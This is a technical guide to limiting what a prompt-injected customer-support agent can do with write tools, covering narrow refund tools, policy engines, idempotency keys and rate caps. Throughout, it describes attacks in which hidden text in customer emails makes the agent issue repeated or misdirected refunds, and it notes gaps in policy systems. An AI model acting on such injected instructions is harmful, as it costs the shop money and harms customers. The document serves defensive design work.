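When a call arrives, the executor checks the arguments against the schema, because the copy in the model's input is only a description and doesn't enforce anything. The executor then looks up the run's ticket in its own records and finds the order linked to that ticket. It confirms that the customer paid for the order and that the unrefunded part covers the requested amount. Finally, it sends the payment provider a request to refund the original payment method.

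The link between ticket and order must come from a source the attacker cannot control. If the shop's software took the order number from the email, a stranger could choose any order by typing its number. The software can set the link when a logged-in customer opens a ticket from the order's page. For other tickets, an employee can set it. The agent must not have a tool that changes the link, because an injected agent could then move the ticket from order to order and refund each one.

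The agent can still obey the hidden paragraph that listed other customers' orders, but with this tool every refund call applies to the order on the open ticket. The money goes back to whoever paid, so a stranger who has bought nothing gains nothing. A dishonest customer can still get money back on a real order, and three calls on an $80 order could return $75. The shop needs idempotency keys and caps to stop repeated refunds.

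The other writes can use the same method. The tag tool accepts a fixed set of tags, and the draft tool takes its recipient from the ticket. Notes and drafts still need free text, and a schema can limit its length but not its meaning.

### Designs that limit what an email can trigger

Even the narrow refund tool falls short of the principle that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from, that untrusted text should be unable to trigger consequential actions. A hostile email can still trigger a $25 refund. They describe six patterns that come closer to the principle, and each makes the agent less flexible:

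| Pattern | How it restricts writes | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed set of actions and never sees their results | Unforeseen requests, and steps that depend on an earlier result |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads untrusted data | Changing the plan in response to the data |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted value, such as yes or no | Tasks that do not divide into separate documents |
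| Dual LLM | One model reads untrusted text but has no tools, while another has tools but never reads the text | Decisions that depend on the wording of the text |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program in advance, and the program makes the calls | Tasks that the model cannot write out in advance |
| Context-minimisation | The system deletes the user's request once it has become a query or an action | Answers that depend on details of the request |

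The action-selector restricts writes the most. In Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' example of a furniture retailer's chatbot, the developers write a list of requests that an honest customer might make. The system compares the meaning of a customer's message with each request on the list, and carries out a request if it is similar enough. An attacker can still craft a message that matches the wrong request, but every request on the list should be safe to carry out.

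A selector for the support desk might offer three actions: refund a damaged item, send tracking details, or pass the ticket to an employee. Ordinary code would fill in every argument. An injection could make the agent choose the wrong action, but it could not combine several into an attack. The agent would be much less useful, though, because it could not look up the order before deciding whether the complaint made sense, and a customer with an unusual question would always have to wait for staff. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues find that a file-organising assistant limited to fixed commands similarly loses most of the flexible searching that made a language model useful.

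Plan-then-execute suits a personal assistant better than a support desk. If a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to the boss, the assistant commits to reading the calendar and then writing to the boss's address. Text hidden in a calendar entry can change the email's contents, but it cannot add a second email or change the recipient. On the support desk, the request and the untrusted text are the same email, so a plan made after reading it offers no protection. The shop would have to base the plan on something else, such as a category the customer picked from a menu.

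Committing to a fixed set of calls doesn't always make them safe either. If an assistant commits only to finding and moving files, an injection could still make it find confidential files and move them to a public drive.

The dual LLM pattern is easier to adapt to the support desk. A model without tools reads the email and fills in a short form, choosing the type of complaint from a fixed list and answering yes or no to whether the customer wants a refund. The agent with the refund tool reads only the form. An injection can falsify the form, as an attacker could by lying about a broken mug, but it can't pass instructions to the agent. The model without tools can also write the draft reply, which the executor attaches to the ticket without showing it to the agent. An attacker could still influence that draft, so an employee has to read it before sending. The form also leaves out anything unusual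 in the customer's story, and the shop has to pay for a second model call on every email.

### Policies that judge each call

A shop with one refund function can write its rules into that function, but a company with hundreds of tools may prefer to keep its rules in one place. It can do this with a policy engine, a program that checks whether the rules allow a proposed action. According to tianpan.co, developers often run Open Policy Agent (OPA), a general-purpose engine, beside a gateway that queries it before each tool call, and each check takes well under a millisecond. OPA's rules can use outside data, so a rule could compare the order in a refund call with the order on the ticket. But OPA's rule language, Rego, takes time to learn, and even rules that sound simple in English can be hard to write in it.

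Progent is a policy system designed for agents. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, define a policy as a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids calls to one tool under conditions on its arguments. Suppose the shop had a refund tool with an order field and wanted to handle a ticket about order 48213. In a simplified form of Progent's notation, its policy might include these rules:

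```text
forbid add_tag      when { tag = "refund-approved" }
allow  add_tag      when { tag in ["damaged", "late"] }
allow  refund_order when { order_id = "48213"
                           and 0 < amount_cents
                           and amount_cents <= 2500 }
```

For each call, Progent checks the tool's "forbid" rules before its "allow" rules. The first rule whose conditions hold decides the outcome. If no rule applies, Progent blocks the call. It therefore allows a $12 refund on order 48213 but blocks a $40 refund or a refund on any other order. The conditions can use only the call's arguments and fixed values, so trusted software has to write the order number into the policy for each ticket.

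By default, Progent returns an error message for a blocked call that gives the reason and tells the agent to try other tools or arguments. This helps an agent recover from a mistake, but it also prompts a hijacked agent to keep trying. Progent can instead end the run or ask a person. For a blocked refund, the shop would do better to end the run and pass the ticket to staff.

#### When a model writes the policy

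Shi and colleagues consider it impractical to write a separate policy by hand for every task, so they have a language model write the policies. In their example, a user asks an assistant to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The model first allows only a search for that email. The assistant finds that Alice wants a summary of recent emails posted to Slack, a workplace chat service, so the model proposes allowing the tools for reading email and posting to Slack. One of the recent emails contains an instruction for the assistant to forward the inbox to a stranger.

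Progent needs to accept useful policy updates without letting a hostile email add permissions. It applies a new policy automatically only if that policy allows no call that the current one blocks. It checks this with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. Lowering the refund ceiling from $25 to $20 passes the check. Raising it to $50 fails, because only the new policy would allow a $26 refund. An update that removes ten permissions and adds one also fails. Developers can have a person review failed updates or set Progent to approve or deny them automatically.

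*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because a hostile tool result might lead an update to relax the rules, and because people make mistakes when writing policies by hand. The solver addresses the first problem only if someone reviews each update that loosens the rules or Progent denies all such updates. In Shi and colleagues' own tests, the attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0% even with automatic approval, and 6% of updates needed approval.

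Progent assumes the user's original request is honest, which is a more serious problem for a support desk because its requests come from strangers. If a model wrote the policy from an attacker's email, the policy could suit the attacker. The shop should write its policy by hand and leave the automatic updates off. Progent supports such fixed policies and checks them before any that a model wrote.

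The fixed policy needs explicit "forbid" rules because Shi and colleagues' algorithm passes a call to the model-written policy whenever no fixed rule applies to it. Suppose the fixed policy's only refund rule allows refunds up to $25. A $40 refund doesn't match that rule, so a model-written rule could allow it. Shi and colleagues' claim that adding a model-written policy can never allow more than the fixed one does therefore doesn't follow from their algorithm. Adding a fixed rule that forbids refunds above $25 closes this gap.

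#### What a check on single calls misses

Progent judges each call separately, so it allows a sixtieth refund if the first was acceptable. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that Progent and similar systems also miss attacks that develop over several rounds of conversation or pass through several agents. In a "confused deputy" attack, for example, an agent with few permissions gets one with more permissions to act for it.

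SEAGENT labels every agent, tool and database, records how information moves between them, and applies its rules to the whole path. In a smart home, a rule could stop an agent from opening the front door after it has read a guest's message. The same kind of rule would be too strict for refunds on a support desk, because every run starts with a stranger's email. It would suit blocking harmful combinations of writes, such as changing a customer's email address and then resending an order confirmation.

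### Blocking write tools by identity

Cloud providers can apply a much simpler rule through their existing access controls. Google Cloud's *Prevent read-write MCP tool use* gives an example of a deny policy that blocks every identity from calling any MCP tool without a read-only annotation. A tool with no annotation counts as a write tool, and a call to it returns an error. An administrator can apply the policy to a single project or a whole organisation, and can write conditions for a particular application or tool.

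This policy suits an agent that should never write, such as one that searches old tickets for common complaints. If a developer later connects the agent to a server with a delete tool, the policy blocks that tool even if nobody notices the change. But the policy relies on each tool's annotation, so it won't block a write tool that is wrongly marked read-only.

Google Cloud enforces these conditions only on the permission to call MCP tools. If the agent's account also has permission to delete records through the ordinary API, and the agent can run a command that does so, the policy does not apply. The administrator has to remove that permission separately.

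### Where to put the check

The shop can check a write in the server that provides the tool, in a gateway between the agent and its servers, or at the destination that carries out the write:

| Place | What it can check | What bypasses it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool server | Arguments and the shop's own records | Another tool or script with the same key |
| Gateway | Calls to every server behind it | Built-in tools and direct connections |
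| Destination | Every request made with a given key | Another key with wider permissions |

The tool server is the best place for detailed rules because it already has to look up the ticket and the order, so it can easily compare them. But its rules cover only its own tools. If another team gives the agent a reporting server whose database account can also change records, the checks in the refund function won't stop the agent from using that server to edit an order.

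A gateway can apply the same rules to many servers and keep one log, as Cloudflare's WriteGuard does. A gateway can also hold the credentials. Ping Identity's *What is Agent Privilege* describes a commercial gateway that adds credentials to requests, grants access for a limited time and applies rules to individual tools.

A gateway can check only the calls that pass through it. Users can install Progent as a proxy by pointing the agent at the proxy's address, without changing the agent's code. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the proxy misses built-in tools that do not go through an outside MCP server. Developers can cover those tools too by instead adding Progent to the agent's program with a few lines of code, but a hijacked agent that can run commands on the same machine might then be able to tamper with the check.

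The destination can check every request, including ones from forgotten scripts and stolen keys. If the payment provider offers a key that can issue refunds but not bank payments, no mistake in the shop's software can make that key pay strangers. However, the provider has no record of support tickets, so it cannot check whether a refund belongs to the open ticket.

The shop should therefore start with the most restricted keys its providers offer and put the ticket and amount checks in the executor, which here is also the tool server. With only four writes, the shop does not need a gateway yet. If the payment provider only offers keys with full access, the executor must be the only program that has one. Anyone who can change the executor's code can then move any amount of the shop's money.

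## Using idempotency keys to stop repeated actions

The executor can still pay the same refund twice, because a repeated request passes the same checks as the original. An operation is idempotent if doing it several times has the same effect as doing it once. Closing a ticket is idempotent, but refunding $12 is not, because each refund takes another $12 from the shop. The caller can make a retry harmless by sending the same idempotency key with it as with the original request, because the receiving system carries out only one request per key.

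Engineers designed idempotency keys so that trusted software could safely retry a request when the reply was lost. Whether a key also stops an agent that has read a malicious email from repeating an action depends on who chooses the key. A key chosen by the model prevents many accidental repeats, but an attacker can make the model choose a new key each time. The executor should therefore derive the key itself, or the destination should reject repeated actions.

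### When a timeout hides the outcome

Suppose the executor sends the payment provider a request to refund $12 for a broken mug and gets no answer for 30 seconds. The request may never have arrived, the provider may still be processing it, or the refund may have gone through but the reply was lost. The executor can't tell which of these happened. The customer may get nothing if it doesn't retry, or $24 if it does.

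*The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026) proposes a standard solution to this problem. It is a working draft, revised in October 2026, of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The draft defines a header that carries the key on POST and PATCH requests, the web requests that can have a further effect when a program repeats them. It lists Stripe, Adyen and PayPal among the payment companies that already use such keys, though PayPal gives its header a different name.

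Agents make repeats more likely because several layers of software may each retry. A network library can resend a request, and the program that runs the agent can repeat a whole step. According to tianpan.co (2026), the model often calls a tool again when the result looks like an error, and no infrastructure setting controls this. One charge that timed out can become four real charges. Munjal, in slides for an MCP developers' conference in India, counts five layers that retry independently. The attempts multiply, so three layers that each try three times can turn one refund into 27 requests.

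The Model Context Protocol (MCP) recommends that clients pass tool errors back to the model, including failures of an outside service, so that it can try again with adjusted arguments. This is useful when a date was in the wrong format, but risky after a timeout, because the model may change an argument and make a repeat look like a new request.

### How a key works

A payment provider that supports keys could handle a refund as follows:

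1. The provider claims the key by adding it to a table that cannot hold the same key twice. It marks the entry "in progress".
2. It stores a fingerprint of the request with the key, such as a checksum of the order number and amount.
3. It pays the refund.
4. It saves its response and marks the entry "completed".
5. If another request arrives with the same key, it compares the fingerprints. If they match, it returns the saved response without paying again.

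The provider has to claim the key atomically, in a single operation that no other request can interrupt. If it checked for the key and added it in separate steps, it could find no entry for either of two simultaneous requests and make the payment twice.

In the mug example, the retry gets the reply that the executor missed. Stripe's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency* describes the same outcome for a charge, where the server returns the stored result and the customer pays once.

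The table compares the IETF draft's recommendations with the older and larger part of Stripe's interface, API v1, as described in Stripe's *Idempotent requests* and Stripe's *Advanced error handling*:

| Situation | Jena and colleagues | Stripe, API v1 |
|---|---|---|
| No key | Error 400, if the operation requires a key | Carries out the request, without protection against a repeat |
| Same key, different request | Error 422 | Error |
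| Same key, original still running | Error 409 | Error 409 |
| Same key, original finished | A response consistent with the caller's intent | The saved response, even if it was an error |
| Old key | Depends on the expiry policy the server publishes | May run as a new request after 24 hours |

Some software adds a missing key automatically, which can give developers false confidence. In the newer part of its API, Stripe generates a random key for any request that lacks one, according to its *API v2 overview*. A repeat request without a key gets a different random key, so it looks new. Stripe's programming libraries can also generate keys, and they reuse the same key for their own automatic retries. But when the model calls the refund tool a second time, the executor makes a separate call to the library, which generates a new key. Stripe therefore advises applications that retry across separate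 calls or restarts to create and store a key for each operation.

The fingerprint shows when a caller has reused a key for a different request. Without it, a caller that reused the key of a $12 refund for a $20 refund would receive the saved success message from the first refund, and the customer would never get the $20. Stripe has refused such requests since September 2015, according to its *Requests that reuse idempotency tokens but alter request parameters* (2015). Before then, it returned an error only if the caller reused the key at a different endpoint (an address for one type of operation).

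When a retry arrives while the original request is still running, the caller should wait and then resend it with the same key. Stripe warns that a new key could start a second operation. A model that receives the resulting 409 error might well treat it as a failure and start again, so the executor should handle the wait without involving the model.

Keys also expire. Stripe may delete an API v1 key once it is 24 hours old, and a later request with that key then counts as new. API v2 recognises a repeat for 30 days. A support ticket can stay open longer than either, so if a customer replies after five weeks and the agent requests the same refund with the same key, the provider will pay it again. Expiry also causes trouble after an outage. For API v1, Stripe tells developers to stop retrying 24 hours after the original request and find out what happened before they try again with any key.

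### Crashes between the refund and the record

A server can also crash after it pays a refund but before it records the result. When it restarts, the key is still marked "in progress", whether or not the refund went through. Retrying may therefore pay the customer twice, while skipping the refund may leave them with nothing.

For a change within one database, such as a tag on a ticket, the server can save the change and the completed key in a single transaction, so the database keeps both or neither. The executor cannot do this with a refund, because the money moves in another company's system. It should save the request and its key before it contacts the payment provider. After a crash, it sends the saved request with the same key, and the provider either issues the refund, if it hasn't already done so, or returns the earlier result.

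The provider's failures are harder to resolve. Stripe tells developers to treat a 500 error, which signals a fault on the server, as an unknown outcome because the operation may have taken effect. API v1 saves the error and returns it to every retry with the same key until the key is removed. Retrying therefore doesn't issue a second refund, but it also doesn't show whether the customer got the first one. The executor has to look up the refund or wait for a webhook, an automatic message that Stripe sends when something changes. Stripe recommends attaching the shop's own identifier to each new object so that the shop can match it to its records. API v2 is more convenient because it tries to finish the failed work and returns an updated response.

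### Who chooses the key

The provider can only detect that two requests have the same key. Whoever chooses the key therefore decides which requests count as the same action. An agent's key can come from four sources:

- **The model.** The refund tool has a field for the key, and the model fills it in with something like "mug-refund-1".
- **The tool call.** The software that runs the agent gives each of the model's tool calls an identifier, and the executor uses it as the key.
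- **The task and step.** The executor combines the ticket number with the agent's position in its work, such as "ticket 7310, step 4".
- **The business fact.** The executor builds the key from what the action means to the shop, such as "refund of order 48213".

Suppose the agent refunds $12 for the mug on order 48213. The connection drops, and the executor's network library resends the request. All four keys are the same on both attempts, so the customer receives the $12 only once.

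Suppose the library's retries also time out, even though the provider paid on the original attempt. The executor returns an error to the model, which calls the refund tool again with the reason "wrong_item" instead of "damaged". This call has a new identifier and is a new step, so a key based on either one won't match the original, and the customer gets another $12. A model that invents its own keys may not reuse the old one. The key based on the order stays the same. If the executor forwarded the new reason to the provider, the request's fingerprint would differ from the original's and the provider would return an error. That would still prevent a second payment, but the executor can get a useful answer by resending its saved request instead.

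In an injected loop, hidden text in the customer's email tells the agent to refund the same order repeatedly, with a new reference each time. A key invented by the model changes with every call because the model follows that instruction, and a key based on the call identifier or step number changes anyway. Only the key based on the order stays the same and stops the loop. On the earlier $80 order, it cuts the maximum refund a dishonest customer could get from $75 to $25.

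| Source of the key | Network retry | Reworded second call | Injected loop on one order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Stops the repeat | Only if the model repeats the key | Does not stop it |
| Tool call | Stops the repeat | Does not stop it | Does not stop it |
| Task and step | Stops the repeat | Only if the step keeps its number | Does not stop it |
| Business fact | Stops the repeat | Stops it | Stops it |

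The task-and-step key is still useful when the agent's program crashes and resumes from a saved point, because the repeated step keeps its number. But a new run on the same ticket may reach the refund at step 6 instead of step 4, which would give the same refund a different key.

The refund tool should therefore have no field for the idempotency key, and its schema already rejects extra fields. Even with a key based on the order, an attacker with 60 paid orders could open a ticket for each and get 60 refunds.

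### Enforcing one refund per order

Jena and colleagues recommend random keys, which are hard to guess. Stripe accepts a random key or one derived from an object such as a shopping cart. The executor can have the advantages of both by generating a random key once and storing it next to the order number:

```sql
CREATE TABLE agent_refunds (
  order_id      TEXT PRIMARY KEY,
  amount_cents  INTEGER NOT NULL,
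  reason        TEXT NOT NULL,
  provider_key  UUID NOT NULL UNIQUE,
  status        TEXT NOT NULL,
  created_at    TIMESTAMP NOT NULL
);
```

The words "PRIMARY KEY" create a uniqueness rule. The database will reject a second row for the same order, whatever amount or reason the model gives. The executor uses the table in this way:

1. It tries to add a row with the refund's details, a new random key and the status "pending".
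2. If the database accepts the row, the executor sends the refund to the provider with the stored key and records the answer.
3. If the order already has a completed refund, the executor reports this to the agent and sends nothing.
4. If the order has a pending refund less than 24 hours old, the executor resends the stored request with the stored key.
5. If the pending refund is older, the executor passes the ticket to staff, who look up the refund with the provider.

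The 24-hour limit matches Stripe's API v1. A shop with another provider would use that provider's expiry period. Two copies of the executor might reach step 4 at the same time, but they would send the same key, so the provider would pay only once.

When the provider confirms that a refund failed, an API v1 retry with the old key may only return the saved error, so the executor needs a new key to try again. It should replace the key only after confirming that the original refund failed and is no longer running. The agent must have no way to request a new key, or an injected loop could use it to start over.

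The uniqueness rule works for as long as the shop keeps the table, even after the provider has deleted its copy of the idempotency key. It also works when the model, the agent's program or the prompt changes. Like the executor's other checks, it does not cover refunds that another script makes with the payment key. For store credit and other records in the shop's own database, the shop can put the rule on the table that holds the records, so that it applies to every program that writes there.

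### Choosing how much a key covers

A key that covers too much blocks legitimate actions. Suppose a customer reports one broken mug on Monday and another from the same order on Thursday. If the key allows only one refund per order, the agent can't make the second refund. If the provider then replays Monday's success message, the agent may draft an email promising a second refund that will never arrive. Stripe marks replayed responses with a header, and the executor should likewise mark the refund as an old one in its response to the agent.

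The shop could instead allow one refund per item. If the $80 order contained four mugs at $20 each, a dishonest customer could get back the full $80 without an employee looking at the order. The better choice depends on how often customers need a second refund. If they need two a day, the stricter rule costs the shop about $7 a day in staff time, at the same ten minutes per refund and $20 an hour.

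The key should leave out anything the model can vary without changing the action. If it included the amount, an injected agent could request $20.00, then $19.99, then $19.98, and each request would get a new key. If it included the reason, the agent could get four refunds, one for each reason the tool permits. If it included the date, the agent could get another refund every day.

The agent's other writes need different rules:

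- Adding a tag that the ticket already has changes nothing, so tags need no key.
- Comments are harder, and GitHub's safe outputs specification lists creating them as non-idempotent. A key based on the text of an internal note would fail if an injection changed one word each time. The shop can allow one agent note per run, or keep a single note that the agent replaces.
- A ticket can likewise have one current draft reply, so that a loop overwrites the draft instead of filling the queue. The executor should refuse to overwrite a draft that an employee has started editing.

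If a key is not tied to its caller, someone else can claim it first. Suppose several shops use a refund service that looks up requests by key alone. A rival could guess one shop's key, "refund-48213", and use it for a one-cent refund. When the shop sends its real refund with that key, the service returns an error or the rival's saved response. If the rival instead guesses a key the shop has already used, the service can leak the shop's private data to the rival. Jena and colleagues recommend that servers combine each key with information about the client that only the server knows. They also recommend using a fixed format for keys and checking each key before the lookup, since an unchecked key could carry an attack on the server's database. Stripe's API v2 recognises a repeat only within the same account or sandbox (a test environment).

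Separating accounts at the provider does not help when many agents share the shop's account. If the model chose the keys, an injection in one ticket could use up the key for another customer's refund. With the executor's table, the agent can affect only the order linked to its ticket. An injected call could still refund one cent on that order and use up its only automatic refund, which inconveniences the customer and the employee who has to fix it. The shop can reduce this risk by raising the minimum refund.

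### Destinations that do not accept keys

When a system does not accept idempotency keys, the executor can check after a timeout whether the action happened before trying again. If the shop's help desk times out while adding a note, the executor can search the ticket for a reference number that it put in the note. The executor should generate this number itself and save it before adding the note, because searching for the text would fail if the model reworded the note.

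Reading back can give the wrong answer if the list is out of date. Lists in Stripe's API v2 may take time to show recent changes, while the main lists in API v1 are always current. An empty result may also mean that the server is still working on the original request. The executor should therefore wait and check again. It should also allow only one attempt at a time for each action, because two simultaneous attempts could both find nothing and both act.

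Another method is to write an absolute value instead of an increment. A request to set a customer's store credit to $25 has the same effect however often the executor sends it, while a request to add $25 raises the balance each time. But if an employee raises the credit to $40 between two attempts, the retry will erase that change by setting the credit back to $25. The server can prevent this by accepting the new balance only if the current balance is still the one the executor read before its first attempt.

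The executor must calculate the absolute value once and save it. If the executor lets the model read the balance and add $25 on every call, an injected loop will set the credit to $25, then $50, then $75, even though each request is idempotent.

If the executor can do neither, as with many systems that send text messages, it has to risk either repeating the action or omitting it. For a payment, it should record the attempt before acting, never retry automatically, and pass uncertain cases to staff. Staff can send a missing refund a day later, but they can't easily recover a duplicate.

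### What MCP leaves to developers

In the July 2026 revision of MCP, a tool call contains the tool's name and arguments but no standard field for an idempotency key. In March 2026, *wip* (MarlzRana, 2026) proposed adding one to MCP's Python library so that a client could retry a call that timed out. A maintainer closed the proposal the same day because the library can't add fields that the specification lacks. He noted that the project had deferred idempotency keys to a future proposal, which nobody had yet submitted. MCP's idempotentHint annotation doesn't supply a key either.

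The July revision also makes retries more likely. In the previous version, a client whose connection broke could reconnect and collect the rest of a response. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, the revision removes this option and requires the client to resend the lost request with a new request identifier. The identifier therefore cannot serve as an idempotency key.

A server may keep working after its connection to the client breaks. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires the server to treat a closed response stream as a cancellation, but only recommends that it stop as soon as practical. A refund may already have gone through by the time the client resends the request, so the executor has to recognise the repeat from its own records.

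Every copy of the executor must be able to read those records. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), any request can now go to any copy of a server, and the copies don't need shared storage. But if each copy kept used keys only in its own memory, it wouldn't recognize a repeat of a request that another copy had handled. The shop should therefore keep its refund table in one database that all copies use.

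Tools that pause to ask for confirmation need the same protection. Under the new revision, the server replies that it needs more information, and the client repeats the original call with the answer. The server can include saved state in its reply, which the client must send back unchanged. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) recommends that servers tie this state to the authenticated caller and to a digest of the original request, and give it a short expiry. These measures stop another caller from using the state, but the same caller can still use it twice. If an employee approves a refund and the client sends the approval twice, both copies are valid. The specification therefore requires servers to enforce single use where it matters. TinyFish's commentary on the revision likewise concludes that the developer's code determines whether the second call repeats the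 work.

To keep state across several calls, the Model Context Protocol suggests that a server create a handle, such as a shopping basket number, which the model passes back later. A refund tool could work this way, with one call to open a refund and another to complete it, and the server could complete each refund only once. But a hijacked agent could open a new refund each time, so the server would have to apply the one-refund-per-order rule when the agent opens a refund. The server should also check on every call that the caller is allowed to use the handle, because knowing the handle doesn't prove permission.

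In May 2026, two months before the July revision, the US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* warned that MCP does not directly enforce idempotency and that developers may implement it badly or overlook it. The guidance cites the November 2025 version of the protocol, but the warning still applies because the July revision did not add idempotency keys.

The NSA recommends that messages carry expiry times, information for detecting replays, and signatures that tie each request to its time and context. These measures help when an attacker captures a valid refund request and resends it, or when a message arrives late. They do not stop injected instructions from making the agent repeat an action, because the agent creates a new request each time and its software gives each one a valid signature.

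## Setting rate limits and daily caps

An attacker with enough paid orders can pass every check on individual refunds, but the executor can limit how many refunds it makes. Rate limits slow an attack and give staff time to notice it, while the daily cap determines how much money can be lost before they do.

### Calculating the worst case

To find the most an attack could cost, the shop multiplies the daily cap on each type of write by the greatest harm one such write can do. It then adds up the results and multiplies by the number of days until someone stops the agent:

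```text
worst-case loss <= days until stopped
                   x sum over write types of
                     (daily cap x greatest harm per write)
```

Suppose the shop caps refunds at 75 a day, a quarter more than it has ever needed. If an attack starts on Saturday morning and nobody looks at the refunds until Monday morning, the worst case is 75 × $25 × 2, or $3,750.

A cap on total value reduces the worst-case loss. The 60 refunds on the busiest day averaged $12 each, for a total of about $720. If the executor also refuses any refund that would take the day's total above $1,000, the worst case over two days falls to $2,000. An attacker who sets every refund at $25 reaches that cap after 40 refunds. The cap on the number of refunds still helps when the amounts are tiny, because it limits how many customers' orders a hijacked agent can interfere with in a day.

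The agent's other bad writes mostly waste staff time. Suppose the shop caps tags, notes and drafts at 250 each per day, and an employee needs a minute to fix or discard one. Cleaning up a day's 750 bad writes would take 12.5 hours, or $250 at $20 an hour. Two days of this would add $500, bringing the worst case for the whole list to $2,500.

The formula works only if the harm from each write has an upper limit, so it can't cover a draft that leaks a customer's data. The number of days is also a guess about how long staff will go without checking the agent's writes. The shop should use the longest such gap, and after a four-day holiday the refund loss alone could be $4,000.

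A cap limits how many writes the agent makes but not which ones. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may send only one message. An injected message can use up the allowance, and the software then blocks the reply the user wanted.

### Fixed windows, sliding windows and token buckets

The executor can count "75 a day" in several ways, and some of them let an attacker take much more than 75.

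With a fixed window, the executor counts refunds and resets the count at midnight. This is easy to build and explain to staff. But an attacker can make the agent issue 75 refunds just before midnight and 75 just after, using two days' allowance in a few minutes. With the $1,000 value cap, the shop would lose $2,000 before anyone could react. A 48-hour attack from 11 p.m. on Friday to 11 p.m. on Sunday can also use three days' allowances, so a shop with a fixed window should count calendar days in the loss formula.

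With a sliding window, the executor counts the refunds the agent has made in the 24 hours before each request and refuses the request if there are already 75. This requires the time of each refund, which the shop's refund table already records. The agent can then make at most 75 refunds in any 24-hour period, though it could make all 75 in the first minute.

Busy web services often estimate the sliding count instead of storing every request. At noon, for example, the service adds half of yesterday's total to today's, because half of yesterday falls within the last 24 hours. The estimate assumes that yesterday's requests came evenly through the day. If they all came just before midnight, a service with a daily cap of 75 could allow nearly 150 in 24 hours, although it would spread out the second 75. A shop with 75 refunds a day can easily store them all, so it doesn't need to estimate.

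A token bucket also limits bursts. Its tokens are permissions to act, not the tokens a model reads. The bucket gains tokens at a steady rate until it is full, and each refund uses one. If the bucket is empty, the refund has to wait or fail. The textbook chapter *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* explains that a sender with a full bucket can send a burst equal to the bucket's capacity.

If the bucket holds at most b tokens and gains r tokens a day, the agent can make at most b + rt refunds in t days, because it can use only the tokens there at the start and the rt tokens that arrive during the period. Network engineers have relied on this bound for decades. *Specification of Guaranteed Quality of Service* (Shenker, Partridge and Guerin, 1997) requires that the data sent in any period T never exceed M + min(pT, rT + b − M), where M is the largest packet and p is the sender's peak rate. If the peak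 rate is unlimited, this reduces to b + rT.

With a bucket that holds 10 tokens and refills at 65 a day, the agent can make at most 10 + 65 = 75 refunds in any 24 hours. Once it has used the first 10 tokens, it gets another about every 22 minutes. An attack that starts at midnight could make 31 refunds by 8 a.m., while a sliding window would allow all 75.

| Method | Most refunds in ten minutes | Most in any 24 hours | Most in any 48 hours |
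|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window, 75 a day | 150 | 150 | 225 |
| Sliding window, 75 in 24 hours | 75 | 75 | 150 |
| Bucket of 10, refilled at 65 a day | 10 | 75 | 140 |

A bucket can also limit the dollar value of refunds. Networks commonly remove one token per byte instead of one per packet, and the shop can similarly remove one token for each cent refunded. A bucket that holds up to $150 and gains $850 a day allows at most $1,000 in refunds in any 24 hours.

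The bucket can hold up ordinary work even when the day's total is well within the cap. Suppose 60 refund requests arrive evenly between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m. The bucket allows only 42 of them in that time. If the executor queues the other 18, they all go through by about 3:30 a.m., and few customers would mind the wait. The executor should repeat its checks when a queued refund's turn comes, because an employee may have refunded the order by hand in the meantime. In its draft reply, the agent should also promise the refund instead of reporting it as paid.

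### Reserving part of the cap before acting

Any of these limits can fail if two requests arrive at once. With a cap of 75, two copies of the executor might both read a count of 74, each allow its request, and bring the total to 76.

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) tested several agents that shared a budget for model calls. Without a lock on the budget, the agents overspent in all 30 runs. Khan also tried three alternatives, including an ordinary counter with a lock, and none of them overspent in 30 runs. With Khan's own Rust library, a program that gives the same budget to two agents does not compile. With only one agent, a four-line counter worked just as well.

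The executor can avoid the mistake by reserving part of the cap before it acts. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes software for running agents that distinguishes a preliminary check from a reservation. The check rejects an operation that cannot fit within the budget, but it holds nothing back, so another operation can take the same room. A reservation sets the room aside. For the sliding window, the shop can make reservations in its refund table:

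1. The executor opens a database transaction and locks one row that every copy of the executor must lock first.
2. It counts the refunds from the last 24 hours and adds up their amounts. It includes every pending refund, however old.
3. If the new refund would exceed either cap, the executor refuses or queues it.
4. Otherwise, the executor adds the refund to the table as "pending" and commits the transaction, which releases the lock.
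5. It sends the refund to the payment provider.

The executor holds the lock for only a few milliseconds because it releases it before contacting the provider. A retry with the saved idempotency key adds no row, so it doesn't count twice. The same steps work for a token bucket, except that the locked row holds the number of tokens and the time of the last refill.

If the refund times out, the executor should leave the reservation in place. *Agent libOS* releases a reservation when the operation definitely never started, and counts an unclear outcome at the maximum unless it has a better measurement. If the shop's executor released the reservation after every timeout, a slow payment provider could pay out thousands of dollars while the count stayed near zero.

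Reserving budget for a refund is easier than for a model call because the executor has the refund amount in advance. The exact length of a model's output isn't known beforehand, and Khan's default method reserves four to six times the call's actual cost.

### Whose writes to count together

A cap on each agent does not limit the shop's loss if the shop keeps adding agents. Three support agents with a cap of 75 each could make 225 refunds a day between them. The executor can count the same refund in several ways at once:

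| Count for each | Example of a limit | How an attacker gets around it |
|---|---|---|
| Target | One refund per order | Uses many orders |
| User | Two refunds per customer in a month | Uses many customer accounts |
| Agent | 50 refunds a day | Hijacks several agents |
| Organisation | 75 refunds and $1,000 a day | Finds a way to pay that bypasses the executor |

The worst-case calculation should use the organisation's cap, because an attacker can create more customers and orders but not more shops. The narrower limits stop one customer or one faulty agent from using up everybody's allowance. For the customer limit, the executor should identify people by their login, since anyone can forge the sender's address on an email. The executor should also reserve room under all four limits in a single transaction. Otherwise, a refund that fails the last limit could still count against the first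 three.

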